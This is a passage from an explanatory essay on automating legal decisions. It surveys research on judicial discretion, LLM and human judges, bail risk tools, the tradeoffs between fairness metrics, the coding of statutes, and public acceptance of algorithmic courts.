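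The formulas differed a great deal between magistrates. When Manchanda and colleagues compared similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. So a young man's chance of release could depend mostly on which magistrate was sitting, even if both were fairly consistent. This is not rational adjudication in the sense used here, because nobody had stated the criteria, and the magistrates may not have known their own.

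The researchers also read the hearing records for a sample of the unexplained cases. In every one, they found an error in the data, charges in another county that the data left out, or a particular detail that the magistrate had mentioned. The last group is where one would expect to find judgement that a formula misses. The errors are a practical argument for keeping a person involved, since a formula can't detect that somebody has typed in the wrong record.

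Sentencing experiments show the same spread between judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those from 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The article treats this closeness as a sign of accuracy.

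Measuring accuracy against the judges' average favors a model that stays near the middle. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they miss it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 7 years misses it by only one, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the model is worse than three of them. The article acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and calls the average a conservative benchmark. The finding on consistency doesn't depend on that benchmark, and it fits what Partridge and Eldridge found in 1974, when federal judges gave very different sentences on the same files.

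### Choosing the facts

Both laboratory cases came with the facts already settled. The war-crimes file contained a statement of agreed facts, and a previous judge had written findings about the car crash. In a real trial, the judge or jury must decide which evidence to believe, which gives them a way around even the clearest rule. A judge who thinks it silly to fine someone for driving at 56 on an empty road with a limit of 55 can doubt the radar gun's reading instead of questioning the limit.

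Gennaioli and Shleifer (2008), in *Judicial Fact Discretion*, analyse this freedom in a model of accident law. The law in their model is simple, since whoever causes an injury must pay for the harm. But the trial judge decides how large the harm was. Let *h* be the true harm, *w* the award the judge would like to make, and *c* the cost to the judge of distorting the facts. The judge then awards

(*w* + *ch*) / (1 + *c*).

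If the true harm is $100,000 and the judge would like to award $160,000, the award is $130,000 when *c* is 1 and $110,000 when *c* is 5. If nothing discourages distortion (*c* is 0), the judge awards the full $160,000. Gennaioli and Shleifer suggest that *c* is low when the facts are complicated, because a judge can then stress some pieces of evidence and neglect others. A judge can do this without being dishonest, since people tend to believe the witness whose story suits them. Appeals courts do little to prevent it because they rarely reopen questions of fact.

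A judge with no preference about who wins may still bend the facts to avoid reversal by a higher court. Gennaioli and Shleifer illustrate this with the 1950s lawsuit *Garratt v. Dailey*. Ruth Garratt fell while sitting down in her garden and sued her five-year-old nephew Brian for moving the chair. The trial judge believed Brian's account that he had tried to push the chair back under her, and ruled that he had meant no harm. The appeals court sent the case back, holding that Brian would be liable if he had merely known that she was about to sit there. The same judge reviewed the evidence and now found that Brian had known this when he moved the chair.

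Each time, the judge had found the facts that made the law, as he then understood it, easiest to apply, though there may be an innocent explanation. If this is common, a clear rule can make trial records less truthful, because judges will describe messy events in whatever way fits the rule.

Gennaioli and Shleifer also cite research showing that judges appointed by Democratic presidents gave shorter sentences for street crimes than Republican appointees did, even under the federal sentencing guidelines. The difference came partly from the judges' findings of fact. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well rules bind judges in real trials. They also don't show how an LLM would choose between two witnesses who contradict each other.

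### Error or equity?

The judges who departed from the law may have made mistakes, or they may have been practising equity, which means departing from a general rule to do justice in a particular case. Posner and Saran consider both possibilities, and the car-crash experiment provides some evidence for each.

Equity would explain why so many judges avoided the cap. Parker had terrible injuries, and Kansas law would have cut her award by two-thirds. When the law required the cap, 19 of 28 judges departed from the law in her favour, but only 10 of 33 departed from it against her when it required full compensation. Random mistakes would not favour one side so heavily. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap also did so knowingly, because both invoked a public policy exception.

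Still, ten judges wrongly cut Parker's award to a third, which is hard to describe as mercy. Many of the South Dakota judges had also misunderstood the test. The test depends on where the two friends lived at the time of the crash, but these judges concluded that they lived in different states because Rodgers had moved away afterward.

In Posner and Saran's review of the opinions, nine of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly awarded Parker full compensation made this mistake, as did five of the nine who wrongly applied the cap. If judges had used the mistake as an excuse to help Parker, it should have been more common among those who gave her too much than among those who gave her too little. The numbers are small, but the pattern looks more like honest confusion than a search for an excuse.

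Equity is an even less natural explanation of the war-crimes results. A defendant's remorse years later is a good reason to shorten his sentence but a poor one for finding that he never aided the crimes, and a judge who thought otherwise might be expected to say so. Posner and Saran note that remorse could hint at the defendant's state of mind during the war, but none of the judges argued this.

Better experiments could separate the two readings. Researchers could tell judges that the date of the accident is what counts, give them another hour, and let them decide again. Judges who had made a mistake should change their answer, while those who wanted to compensate Parker should look for another way to do so. Researchers could also vary the cap. If judges are practising equity, they should avoid a cap of $50,000 more often than one of $700,000, but if they are confused about where people live,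 the size of the cap should not affect how often they make mistakes. Researchers could also ask other people, without telling them the law, which result they think is fair.

Equity should also produce some agreement between judges, at least if they share a sense of justice. *Legal Realism for Economists* (Stephenson 2009) explains that most legal realists believed judges followed a kind of "real law" rather than their whims, and that this law responded predictably to facts the official rules ignored. The preference for full compensation in the car-crash case could be an example. The bail decisions in Harris County fit less well. If the magistrates there were trying to do justice, they had very different ideas of it, since two magistrates with similar defendants agreed only slightly more often than if they had tossed coins.

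Posner and Saran also defend the judges by arguing that, since GPT-4o decided like the law students, anyone who thinks it was better than the judges must also think that students would make better judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

Most people would not, but that doesn't show that students are worse at applying precedent. Judges also have to run trials, assess witnesses and resist pressure, which students have never practised. Students could be worse at the job as a whole and still be better at applying a precedent in 55 minutes, just as a new driver may remember the highway code better than a taxi driver does. The argument works only if experience taught the judges when to disregard a precedent, which is what is in dispute.

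### The official story

Posner's theory is that the models are so formalistic because they learn from texts that tell what he calls the "official story" of judging. Judges claim in their published opinions to follow the law, and textbooks and civics lessons mostly repeat the claim. LLMs therefore learn how judges justify their decisions, but not what moved them. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, the defendant's character made a large difference to the judges, but none of them mentioned it, so their opinions would give a model no evidence that it mattered.

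When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o for a legal realist decision, the result fit this theory. The opinion discussed the realities of modern warfare and the need for accountability, but upheld the conviction as before. It seemed to use realism to praise the law, whereas a realist judge would sometimes depart from it.

But some other results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Katz and Zamir's models disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, so they had evidently learned more than the official story. GPT-4o leaned towards full compensation in the car-crash case, and mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap in seven of its 21 mistaken opinions. GPT-5 showed no such leaning, though it presumably learned from much the same kind of text. Posner and Saran allow that models may follow formal law because developers train them to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A simpler possibility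 is that newer models are better at working out what the law requires, and do so because their instructions cast them as judges.

If Posner is right, a machine that decides as judges really do would have to let sympathy or a dislike of damage caps affect its decisions, and then write opinions that mention only precedents and statutes. Posner and Saran think a democracy would hardly accept such a machine, even though, on their account, many human judges already do roughly the same thing.

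## What has to be settled before a legal decision can be automated?

Anyone who builds a machine to decide cases must choose whether it should copy what judges do or apply the law as written. Many smaller choices follow, and some come up even when the law is as simple as a speed limit.

### A speed limit in code

In 2013 Lisa Shay, of the West Point military academy, and three colleagues presented an experiment in turning a law into a program. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they asked 52 computer science students to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Working separately, the students had two weeks to write programs that counted violations and issued mock tickets. They all had the same record of a Toyota Prius's speed on a commute of about an hour and the same data on the speed limits along the way.

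Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much of the difference came from the instructions, since the researchers told one group to implement the "letter of the law" and another to implement its intent. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer 2023) reports 498 tickets for the first group and one for the second. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the car rarely exceeded the limit, never by more than 10 miles per hour. The first group therefore issued a ticket about every eight seconds on average, although most police officers would have ignored the driver.

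A programmer who automates speeding tickets has to decide how many offences a driver commits by staying at 58 miles per hour for a minute where the limit is 55. Nobody needed to settle this when an officer with a radar gun took a reading and wrote a ticket. A sensor takes readings continuously, so the minute could count as one offence or dozens, and the programmer has to decide whether a new offence begins if the driver slows to 54 and speeds up again. The Prius also drifted over the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit. A programmer who thinks it unfair to fine anyone for that can allow a margin. But a margin of five miles per hour turns a limit of 55 into 60, and the legislators may have picked 55 because they expected the police to allow five.

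Another group of students received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers' view that the legislature or the police should take such precautions, because interpretations could otherwise vary widely. When the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads that used their own programs, all said no except one, who said she would if she could write in a secret exception for herself. Her answer illustrates Robin Hanson's theory well, though she was only one student and may have been joking.

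Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, suggests the phrase "optimal hypocrisy" for strict laws with limited enforcement, such as highway speed limits. If a machine records every car's speed, someone has to program in some tolerance, raise the limit, or fine nearly everyone. Baseball offers a precedent for programming in tolerance. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the sport's automated system for calling balls and strikes, identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and what the machine enforces.

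### Programmers reading statutes

Longer laws raise more questions of this kind. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies every admissible reading of Italy's electoral law, as enacted, to the full data from the 2022 general election. The text allows more than one calculation, and some readings produce different parliaments. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes a similar problem with tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers spend at the wheel. The regulation is often unclear, but the software has to handle every situation, so programmers end up deciding which drivers have broken the law.

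In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams a passage from the American bankruptcy statute and asked them to write a program that would tell people which of their debts would survive bankruptcy. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the rest had only computer scientists. The passage covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. One person can owe all of these, so the program has to consider each kind separately. Only two teams' programs did this. Several teams thought a debtor could clear a debt from fraud by enrolling in school.

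That was a mistake, but the statute's exception for student loans required a choice, because it lets people escape the debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Most teams without a law student repeated the phrase and left users to decide whether it applied to them. Five of the six teams with a law student made the courts' tests stricter, because they thought a computer needed sharper categories. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not that poor and have even allowed debtors a little money for a pet.

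These teams changed the law because the change was easier to code, and they did not notice their errors. Nobody on the teams set out to be hard on debtors. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their programs to decide real cases, but none of the law students were. The participants were students who spent a few hours on the task, so a professional team with a proper budget should do better. But Escher and colleagues point out that people often build real legal software in a hurry too.

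The legal scholar Frank Pasquale predicts in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, just as attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed. He may be right about most laws, but *One Vote, Several Parliaments* mentions researchers who turned the French tax code into verified software. Tax authorities had been putting numbers into the tax code long before then.

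### A bail decision, step by step

Suppose police arrest a 20-year-old for stealing a car, and the county wants a machine to decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. The legal text offers little help. Massachusetts, for example, tells judges to consider the alleged crime, the likely penalty, the risk of flight, family ties, employment and criminal record, among other things, but lets them decide how much weight to give each factor.

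The county first needs an objective. Casey and Niblett, in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), point out that lawmakers can be vague about their aims when people will apply the law, but not when an algorithm will. A machine told only to minimise road accidents would set every speed limit at zero. A bail algorithm told only to minimise crime would jail everybody, so the county has to decide how much weight to give the harm jail does. It also has to decide which harms to count. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, whose work Beyer describes, complains that current tools count missed hearings and new crimes but ignore lost jobs and children separated from their parents. If the young man is bringing up a daughter alone, a judge might release him for that reason, but a tool with no record of the daughter can't.

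Casey and Niblett suggest that lawmakers who can't agree on an objective could instead have the machine predict what past judges would have done. They think this could work for questions such as whether somebody is an employee or an independent contractor, if people are happy with the courts' results but can't agree on the reasons. But the machine would copy any bias the judges shared, and the law would stop developing because there would be few new human decisions to learn from. It is also unclear how the machine should copy judges who disagree. If 60% of magistrates would release the young man, a machine that releases everyone like him turns a 60% chance into a certainty. Releasing six in ten of them at random would copy the magistrates more faithfully, but hardly anyone would defend it.

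The county then has to choose the data. Police and court records show who got arrested again, which isn't the same as who committed a crime. If officers patrol the young man's neighbourhood heavily, he will have a longer record than someone who behaved the same way elsewhere. There is also no record of what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the designers have to estimate it.

Suppose the tool gives him a 30% chance of committing a crime if released. The county still needs a threshold. Let *C* be the harm done if he goes free and commits a crime, and *J* the harm of jailing him if he would have stayed out of trouble. If the risk is *p*, jail does less expected harm than release when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*J*, which means when

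*p* > *J* / (*J* + *C*).

If the county thinks both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and he goes home. If it thinks the crime would be three times as bad as the needless jailing, the threshold is 25% and he goes to jail on the same prediction.

### Judges who override the score

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used data mainly from New York to estimate how much better than judges an algorithm could decide whom to jail before trial. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), their simulation suggested that using an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. It could also reduce racial disparities. But Kleinberg and colleagues warned that "decisions that appear bad may simply reflect different goals". A judge who releases a risky 20-year-old may have underestimated the risk, or may have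 recognized it and thought him too young for jail.

Stevenson and Doleac studied what happens when judges get risk scores they are free to ignore. In the early 2000s, Virginia started giving judges risk scores to use in sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. Offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of leniency got sentences about 23% shorter than those who just missed it, though judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Sentences became shorter for low scorers and longer for high scorers, so total imprisonment hardly changed. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

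Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so nearly every risk tool weights age heavily, whereas judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Virginia's tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the judges' departures from the tool suggest "alternative objectives". They estimate that always following it would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

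These departures weren't necessarily mistakes, because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk, and many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. This argument is weaker for bail, which is meant only to prevent flight and crime, but Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers there too. A legislature that agreed with the judges could raise the threshold for defendants under 23. It would then have to announce how much extra crime it would accept to keep young people out of jail, and Calabresi and Bobbitt thought societies avoid such statements.

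When judges overrode the score, they were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended sentence, but their sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover, because voters would find it harder to blame them for leniency that a tool seemed to support.

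Later evidence is not much more favorable to judges as forecasters. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, cites a 2023 study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, which found that around 10% of judges did better than a tool that predicted reoffending. A court system could let only those judges override the tool. To find them, it would have to compare judges by name, which France has made a crime.

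### Fair in which sense?

The designers also have to decide what it means to treat groups equally. A 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which Beyer summarises, found that a risk tool flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones, and mislabelled white offenders as low risk more often than black ones. These differences can occur even if the tool is equally accurate for both groups in other respects.

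Imagine a tool that assesses two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffenders flagged** | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| **Flags that are right** | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| **Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged** | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But a person who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

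Better programming can't remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group who will reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches, and *a* the share of its flags that are right. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags must then be

*b* / (1 − *b*) × *c* × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

If *a* and *c* are the same for both groups, the result depends on *b*. It is 40% when *b* is 50% and 10% when *b* is 20%. A tool that flags some reoffenders can have equal results for both groups on all three measures only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or everyone it flags reoffends.

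If the designers managed to wrongly flag only 10% of non-reoffenders in group A as well, while still catching 30 reoffenders, five of group A's 35 flags would be wrong. Its flags would then be right 86% of the time, compared with 60% in group B, and a judge who treated all flags alike would jail people in group B on weaker evidence. The designers have to choose which inequality to accept, and people who agree on every number in the table can choose differently.

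This arithmetic applies to human judges too. A judge working without an algorithm also wrongly jails some share of each group, but usually nobody calculates it. The difference in reoffending may also be smaller than it appears. Stevenson and Doleac note that criminal records can reflect unequal policing as much as actual crime. If police arrest people in group A for things they ignore in group B, the figures of 50 and 20 are wrong.

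### Personal speed limits

If a legislature could say exactly what it wanted, a machine might work out the best command for each person. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, call such a command a *micro-directive*. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and the machine would use data to turn it into a simple instruction when somebody needed one. Traffic lights already work a little like this. In a later essay, Casey and Niblett compare a yield sign to a standard and a stop sign to a clunky rule, while a smart traffic light uses traffic data to show each driver red or green. A dashboard could similarly show one speed limit in fog and another at noon on a dry road. The instruction would be clear, like a rule, and would fit the circumstances, like a good standard. They therefore expect the trade-off between rules and standards to disappear.

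Until then, cheaper computing could push the law toward either rules or standards. In the invented example that illustrated Kaplow's model, the rule broke even at 500 cases. If AI lowers the cost of each case under the standard from $2,000 to $400, the break-even point rises to 4,500 cases. If AI instead lowers the cost of making the rule from $1,000,000 to $280,000, the break-even point falls to 100 cases. If both happen, it is 900 cases, so fewer rules would be worth writing than before AI.

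In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the legal scholar John McGinnis expects computing to favour standards by reducing their main disadvantage, the difficulty of predicting how courts will apply them. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, thinks AI could also make clear rules more expensive to apply. Anyone can give a chatbot a clear exclusion and a sympathetic story and get back reasons why the exclusion doesn't apply. If arguments like these raised the cost of applying the rule in the original example from $200 to $1,100 per case, the rule would break even at 1,000 cases instead of 500.

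Micro-directives could make nearly all of these costs trivial, but not the cost of agreeing on the goal. Part of the million dollars for the rule pays for research, which AI can do, and part pays for bargaining among legislators, which AI mostly can't do. If the bargaining costs $280,000, the rule will still cost that much no matter how good AI becomes.

In Hart's terms, data can reduce lawmakers' ignorance of fact but doesn't resolve their indeterminacy of aim. Micro-directives make this indeterminacy a more serious problem, because lawmakers have to state beforehand how much weight each aim gets instead of leaving that to a judge. Casey and Niblett largely accept this in their later essay. They think disagreement about purposes will probably be the biggest obstacle, and that conventional law may survive in fields like sentencing, where deterrence and retribution lead to different results.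 So their prediction is most convincing where people already agree on what the law is for.

Even in traffic law, someone has to decide whether a driver's age may affect the speed limit. A machine that set limits by accident risk would probably make a 20-year-old drive more slowly than a 45-year-old on the same road. Casey and Niblett also suggest that, to prevent tax avoidance, a government could fix its algorithm in advance but reveal the result only after the taxpayer has acted. This would stop officials from changing the rules afterwards, but taxpayers would have to act without knowing what the law required, as Rudy Stanko did when he drove at 85 miles per hour.

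### Choosing a model

When a court or firm uses an LLM, some of the value choices are already built into the model. Suppose a company has promised a machine to one customer, and another customer offers more for it. If the company breaks its promise, it will owe the first customer $2,000 in damages, so it gains if the second customer pays over $2,000 extra. Holmes thought that a duty to keep a contract meant only that you must pay damages if you don't. Other legal thinkers regard breaking a contract as a wrong that money doesn't fully repair.

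In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five AI systems for advice on this kind of problem and collected 158,388 decisions. On identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly worked out that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so differences in arithmetic do not explain the gap.

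The prompt also affected the recommendations in ways that would be hard to predict. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney raised its rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points, but the same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 21 points. When the contract fixed the damages, the models recommended breach more often, by an average of 8.9 points. Experiments have found the same tendency in people, who seem to read such a clause as permission to breach.

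The models in the study gave advice to one side rather than court rulings. Newer models have since replaced them, and Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software. The results are also compatible with the formalism GPT-5 showed when it decided the car-crash case, because someone who breaks a contract and pays the damages has usually done all the law requires. But a small business that asks a chatbot whether to honour a deal is unlikely to know that another chatbot would have given the opposite advice. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use, and that parties who expect to rely on AI consider naming a "model of record" in the contract.

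### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Some judges have used LLMs for the narrower task of working out what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), an American federal appeals court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom found dictionaries unhelpful. If landscaping had to be natural, it would exclude walkways and accent lights, and if it had to be decorative, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Newsom asked LLMs and suggested in a separate opinion that judges might consider doing the same, although the answers would not have changed the outcome. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he compared many answers from several models to see what they had in common.

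Some evidence supports this. *Generative Gap Filling* describes a test in which researchers hid a term of a contract and asked people and LLMs to work it out from the rest. Laypeople succeeded about half the time, lawyers and law students did slightly better, and the models succeeded nearly nine times in ten. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) compared people's judgements of what is reasonable with over 10,000 simulated ones. Like people, some models gave more weight to whether a precaution was common practice than to whether it was worth its cost. The models generally responded to the same factors as people but often weighted them differently. Arbel thinks judges could use such models to check their intuitions, which critics often call elitist, and that the models could also help litigants who can't afford surveys or mock trials.

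Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) are much less impressed in *Not ready for the bench*, where they found that models gave different interpretations when the format of the question changed, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Both sets of findings can be true. A hidden contract term has a correct answer, and contracts are similar enough for a model to guess it. Whether a trampoline is landscaping may have no correct answer for a model to recover, and judges are likely to ask that sort of question. Nielsen and colleagues worry that judges will turn to LLMs mostly in hard cases, where the models may be least reliable, and that an ordinary chat window will hide this by showing a single answer.

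Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using LLMs to find the ordinary meaning of a law exposes judges' discretion rather than removing it. Newer models may well be more consistent, but someone would still have to choose the question, the model and the number of answers to collect. More fundamentally, someone has to decide that the law should mean what most people would take it to mean. An insurer might argue that "landscaping" should mean what it means in the insurance trade, and no survey of ordinary speakers, real or simulated, can settle that.

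### Who ends up choosing?

Critics of automation often argue that it only moves political choices to the people who design the machines. The students who coded the speed limit and the bankruptcy statute are a good example. When they chose a margin or defined hardship, they were making decisions about other people's money, and voters had no say.

But programmers make only the choices that others leave to them. *When logic lays down the law* proposes that laws of this kind should be as precise as a mathematical text, and considers making the algorithm itself the official law. A legislature that did this would be choosing the margin openly, as Montana's legislature did when it eventually chose a speed limit of 75 mph. Judges can also keep some of the choices, as they did in Virginia. A study of a court in Shenzhen, cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found that judges there decided the outcome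 first and then prompted an LLM to write the justification.

With LLMs, the designers may not have made a choice at all. Nobody at OpenAI is likely to have decided that GPT-5 should always favour breaking a contract. Its advice probably emerged from training that had other aims, and whoever buys the model adopts that view of promises without knowing it. The view is still contestable, but there is nobody to ask for the reasons behind it.

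Automation does remove one kind of discretion. If the county sets its threshold at 25%, every defendant with a 30% risk goes to jail, whichever magistrate would have heard the case. One political decision replaces thousands of small ones, and if the county publishes that decision, it is easier to find and argue about. But a harsh threshold would affect every defendant, not only those who would have come before a harsh magistrate.

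Many such decisions cause no dispute. At the conference where Shay's colleagues presented the speeding experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden said that TurboTax, a program for preparing American tax returns, involves a lot of judgement about what the tax code means. According to Robohub's report, the tax authorities accept those judgements more or less without question.

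## Where do people and governments accept decisions by machines?

Tax software interprets the law for millions of Americans, and few of them mind. Yet hardly anyone has let a machine decide a lawsuit. One possible reason is that machines are not good enough at judging, although Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than federal judges did. Another is that people prefer human judgement in itself, and would want a human judge however good the machine was.

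### John Smith's bad luck

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether Americans think a machine can judge fairly. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a short story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case in all three versions. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is waiting to be sentenced for manslaughter because he waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery and she died of a heart attack.

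Some participants read that a person had made the decision, and others read that an algorithm had. The story described both as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John got a hearing and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated how fair the procedure was on a scale from 1 to 7.

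On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the person. One might expect people to mind a machine more when it sends someone to prison than when it refuses a refund, but the gap was not detectably different between the three stories. A second experiment in March 2021 used only the bail story, with 5,086 people, and found a gap of 0.58. Its estimates imply these average ratings:

| | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
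|---|---|---|---|
| **No hearing** | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| **Hearing** | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| **Reasoning hard to follow** | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| **Reasoning easy to follow** | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing and clear reasoning each improved the ratings of both the human judge and the algorithm, so the algorithm remained at least half a point behind. The gap seemed to widen, though chance could explain that. Chen and colleagues write that hearings and explanations can close the gap, by which they mean that participants thought an algorithm offering both was about as fair as a human judge offering neither. This comparison matters for small disputes, where a court may not be able to afford a proper hearing before a person. It doesn't show that people are indifferent between a human judge and an algorithm when both offer the same hearing.

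The researchers also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it had not understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had not been able to present his case for only 2%. On these figures, more accurate and thorough machines could remove much of the objection.

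The order of these percentages seems more trustworthy than their size, because they rest on an assumption that nobody can check. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it poorly on everything, including accuracy. The story told participants that the algorithm was very accurate, but many evidently did not believe it. So the experiment doesn't quite test how people would feel about a machine they knew to be as good as a judge.

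Participants were also rating someone else's case. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges "cannot reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard". A hearing before the algorithm did raise its rating by about 0.2 points, so participants saw some value in it for John, but they might think differently after an algorithm ruled against them in their own case.

### Adding a human signature

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 people, added a third kind of court, in which a human judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. According to an abstract from the Tinbergen Institute (2025), some participants read that this judge had reviewed the case thoroughly and others that the review was brief. Both groups rated the mixed court about as fair as a purely human one. *AI, Human, and Hybrid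 Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

The brief review's success is worrying because a judge who spends a minute on an algorithm's recommendation will rarely find its mistakes. Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate. The cheapest way for a court to win public approval would be to hire a few judges to sign whatever the machine produced.

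Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, did find that judges were seen as less legitimate when they combined their expertise with an AI tool. They asked 1,800 Americans about a judge who relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. The average legitimacy scores were 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14 out of 5, respectively. The differences are tiny, but that may be partly because the scale included general statements such as "Judges are fair and impartial", and a story about one judge is unlikely to change anyone's view of judges in general.

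A different measure in the same study showed a much larger effect. Participants picked words to describe what they had read. Each positive word, such as "honesty", added a point, and each negative word, such as "biased", subtracted one. The judge who used expertise alone scored 7.2, the one who also used AI scored 5.6, and the one who relied on AI scored 1.4. People seem to tolerate a judge who consults a machine but think badly of one who lets it decide.

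### Who minds least?

Robin Hanson suspects that people accept discretion because they expect to benefit from it. If so, people who expect to suffer from it should be more willing to accept a machine. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of black adults said that courts and police treat black people less fairly than white people. Some evidence fits Hanson's explanation. The Tinbergen abstract reports a smaller gap between human and robot courts among black participants than among white ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which ethnic and racial minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, although people in general preferred human judges.

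Chen and colleagues also found that adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. Perhaps a judge's review does less to reassure people who distrust judges. The evidence from Fine and colleagues is weaker. Their black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings overall, but the study did not detect a racial difference in how much the use of AI lowered those ratings.

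Outside the United States, the results depend on what the machine does. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* surveyed 2,246 people in Kenya, where courts have a backlog of about half a million cases. It asked about courts guided by legal research from either a person or "a special computer program". Kenyans rated the two courts' decisions as almost equally legitimate, at 3.51 and 3.49 out of 5. A judge still made the decision in both courts, so these ratings apply only to AI that helps judges with research.

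The Kenyan survey also tested whether people preferred decisions that followed the letter of a rule or its purpose. In one story, a man called Martin rides a motorcycle taxi in a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, breaking a ban that exists to protect shoppers. Across four such stories, people slightly preferred decisions that followed the rule's purpose, but in Martin's case they thought it more legitimate to find that he had broken the rule. They may have reasoned that a motorcycle in a mall is dangerous whatever the rider's motives.

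Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, asked 793 Swiss students about a machine that convicts or acquits people of a minor assault with no human involved. On a five-point scale, they found the machine 0.26 points more acceptable if it always decided identical cases alike, and 0.45 points more acceptable if it could empathise with the accused and the victim. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large among students who cared strongly about their connections with other people as among those who cared less.

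These students wanted both consistency and empathy, as most people do from a human judge. A wish for empathy can be partly a wish for accuracy, because a judge who grasps how the accused felt may reach a more accurate verdict. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that understanding explained little of the American gap.

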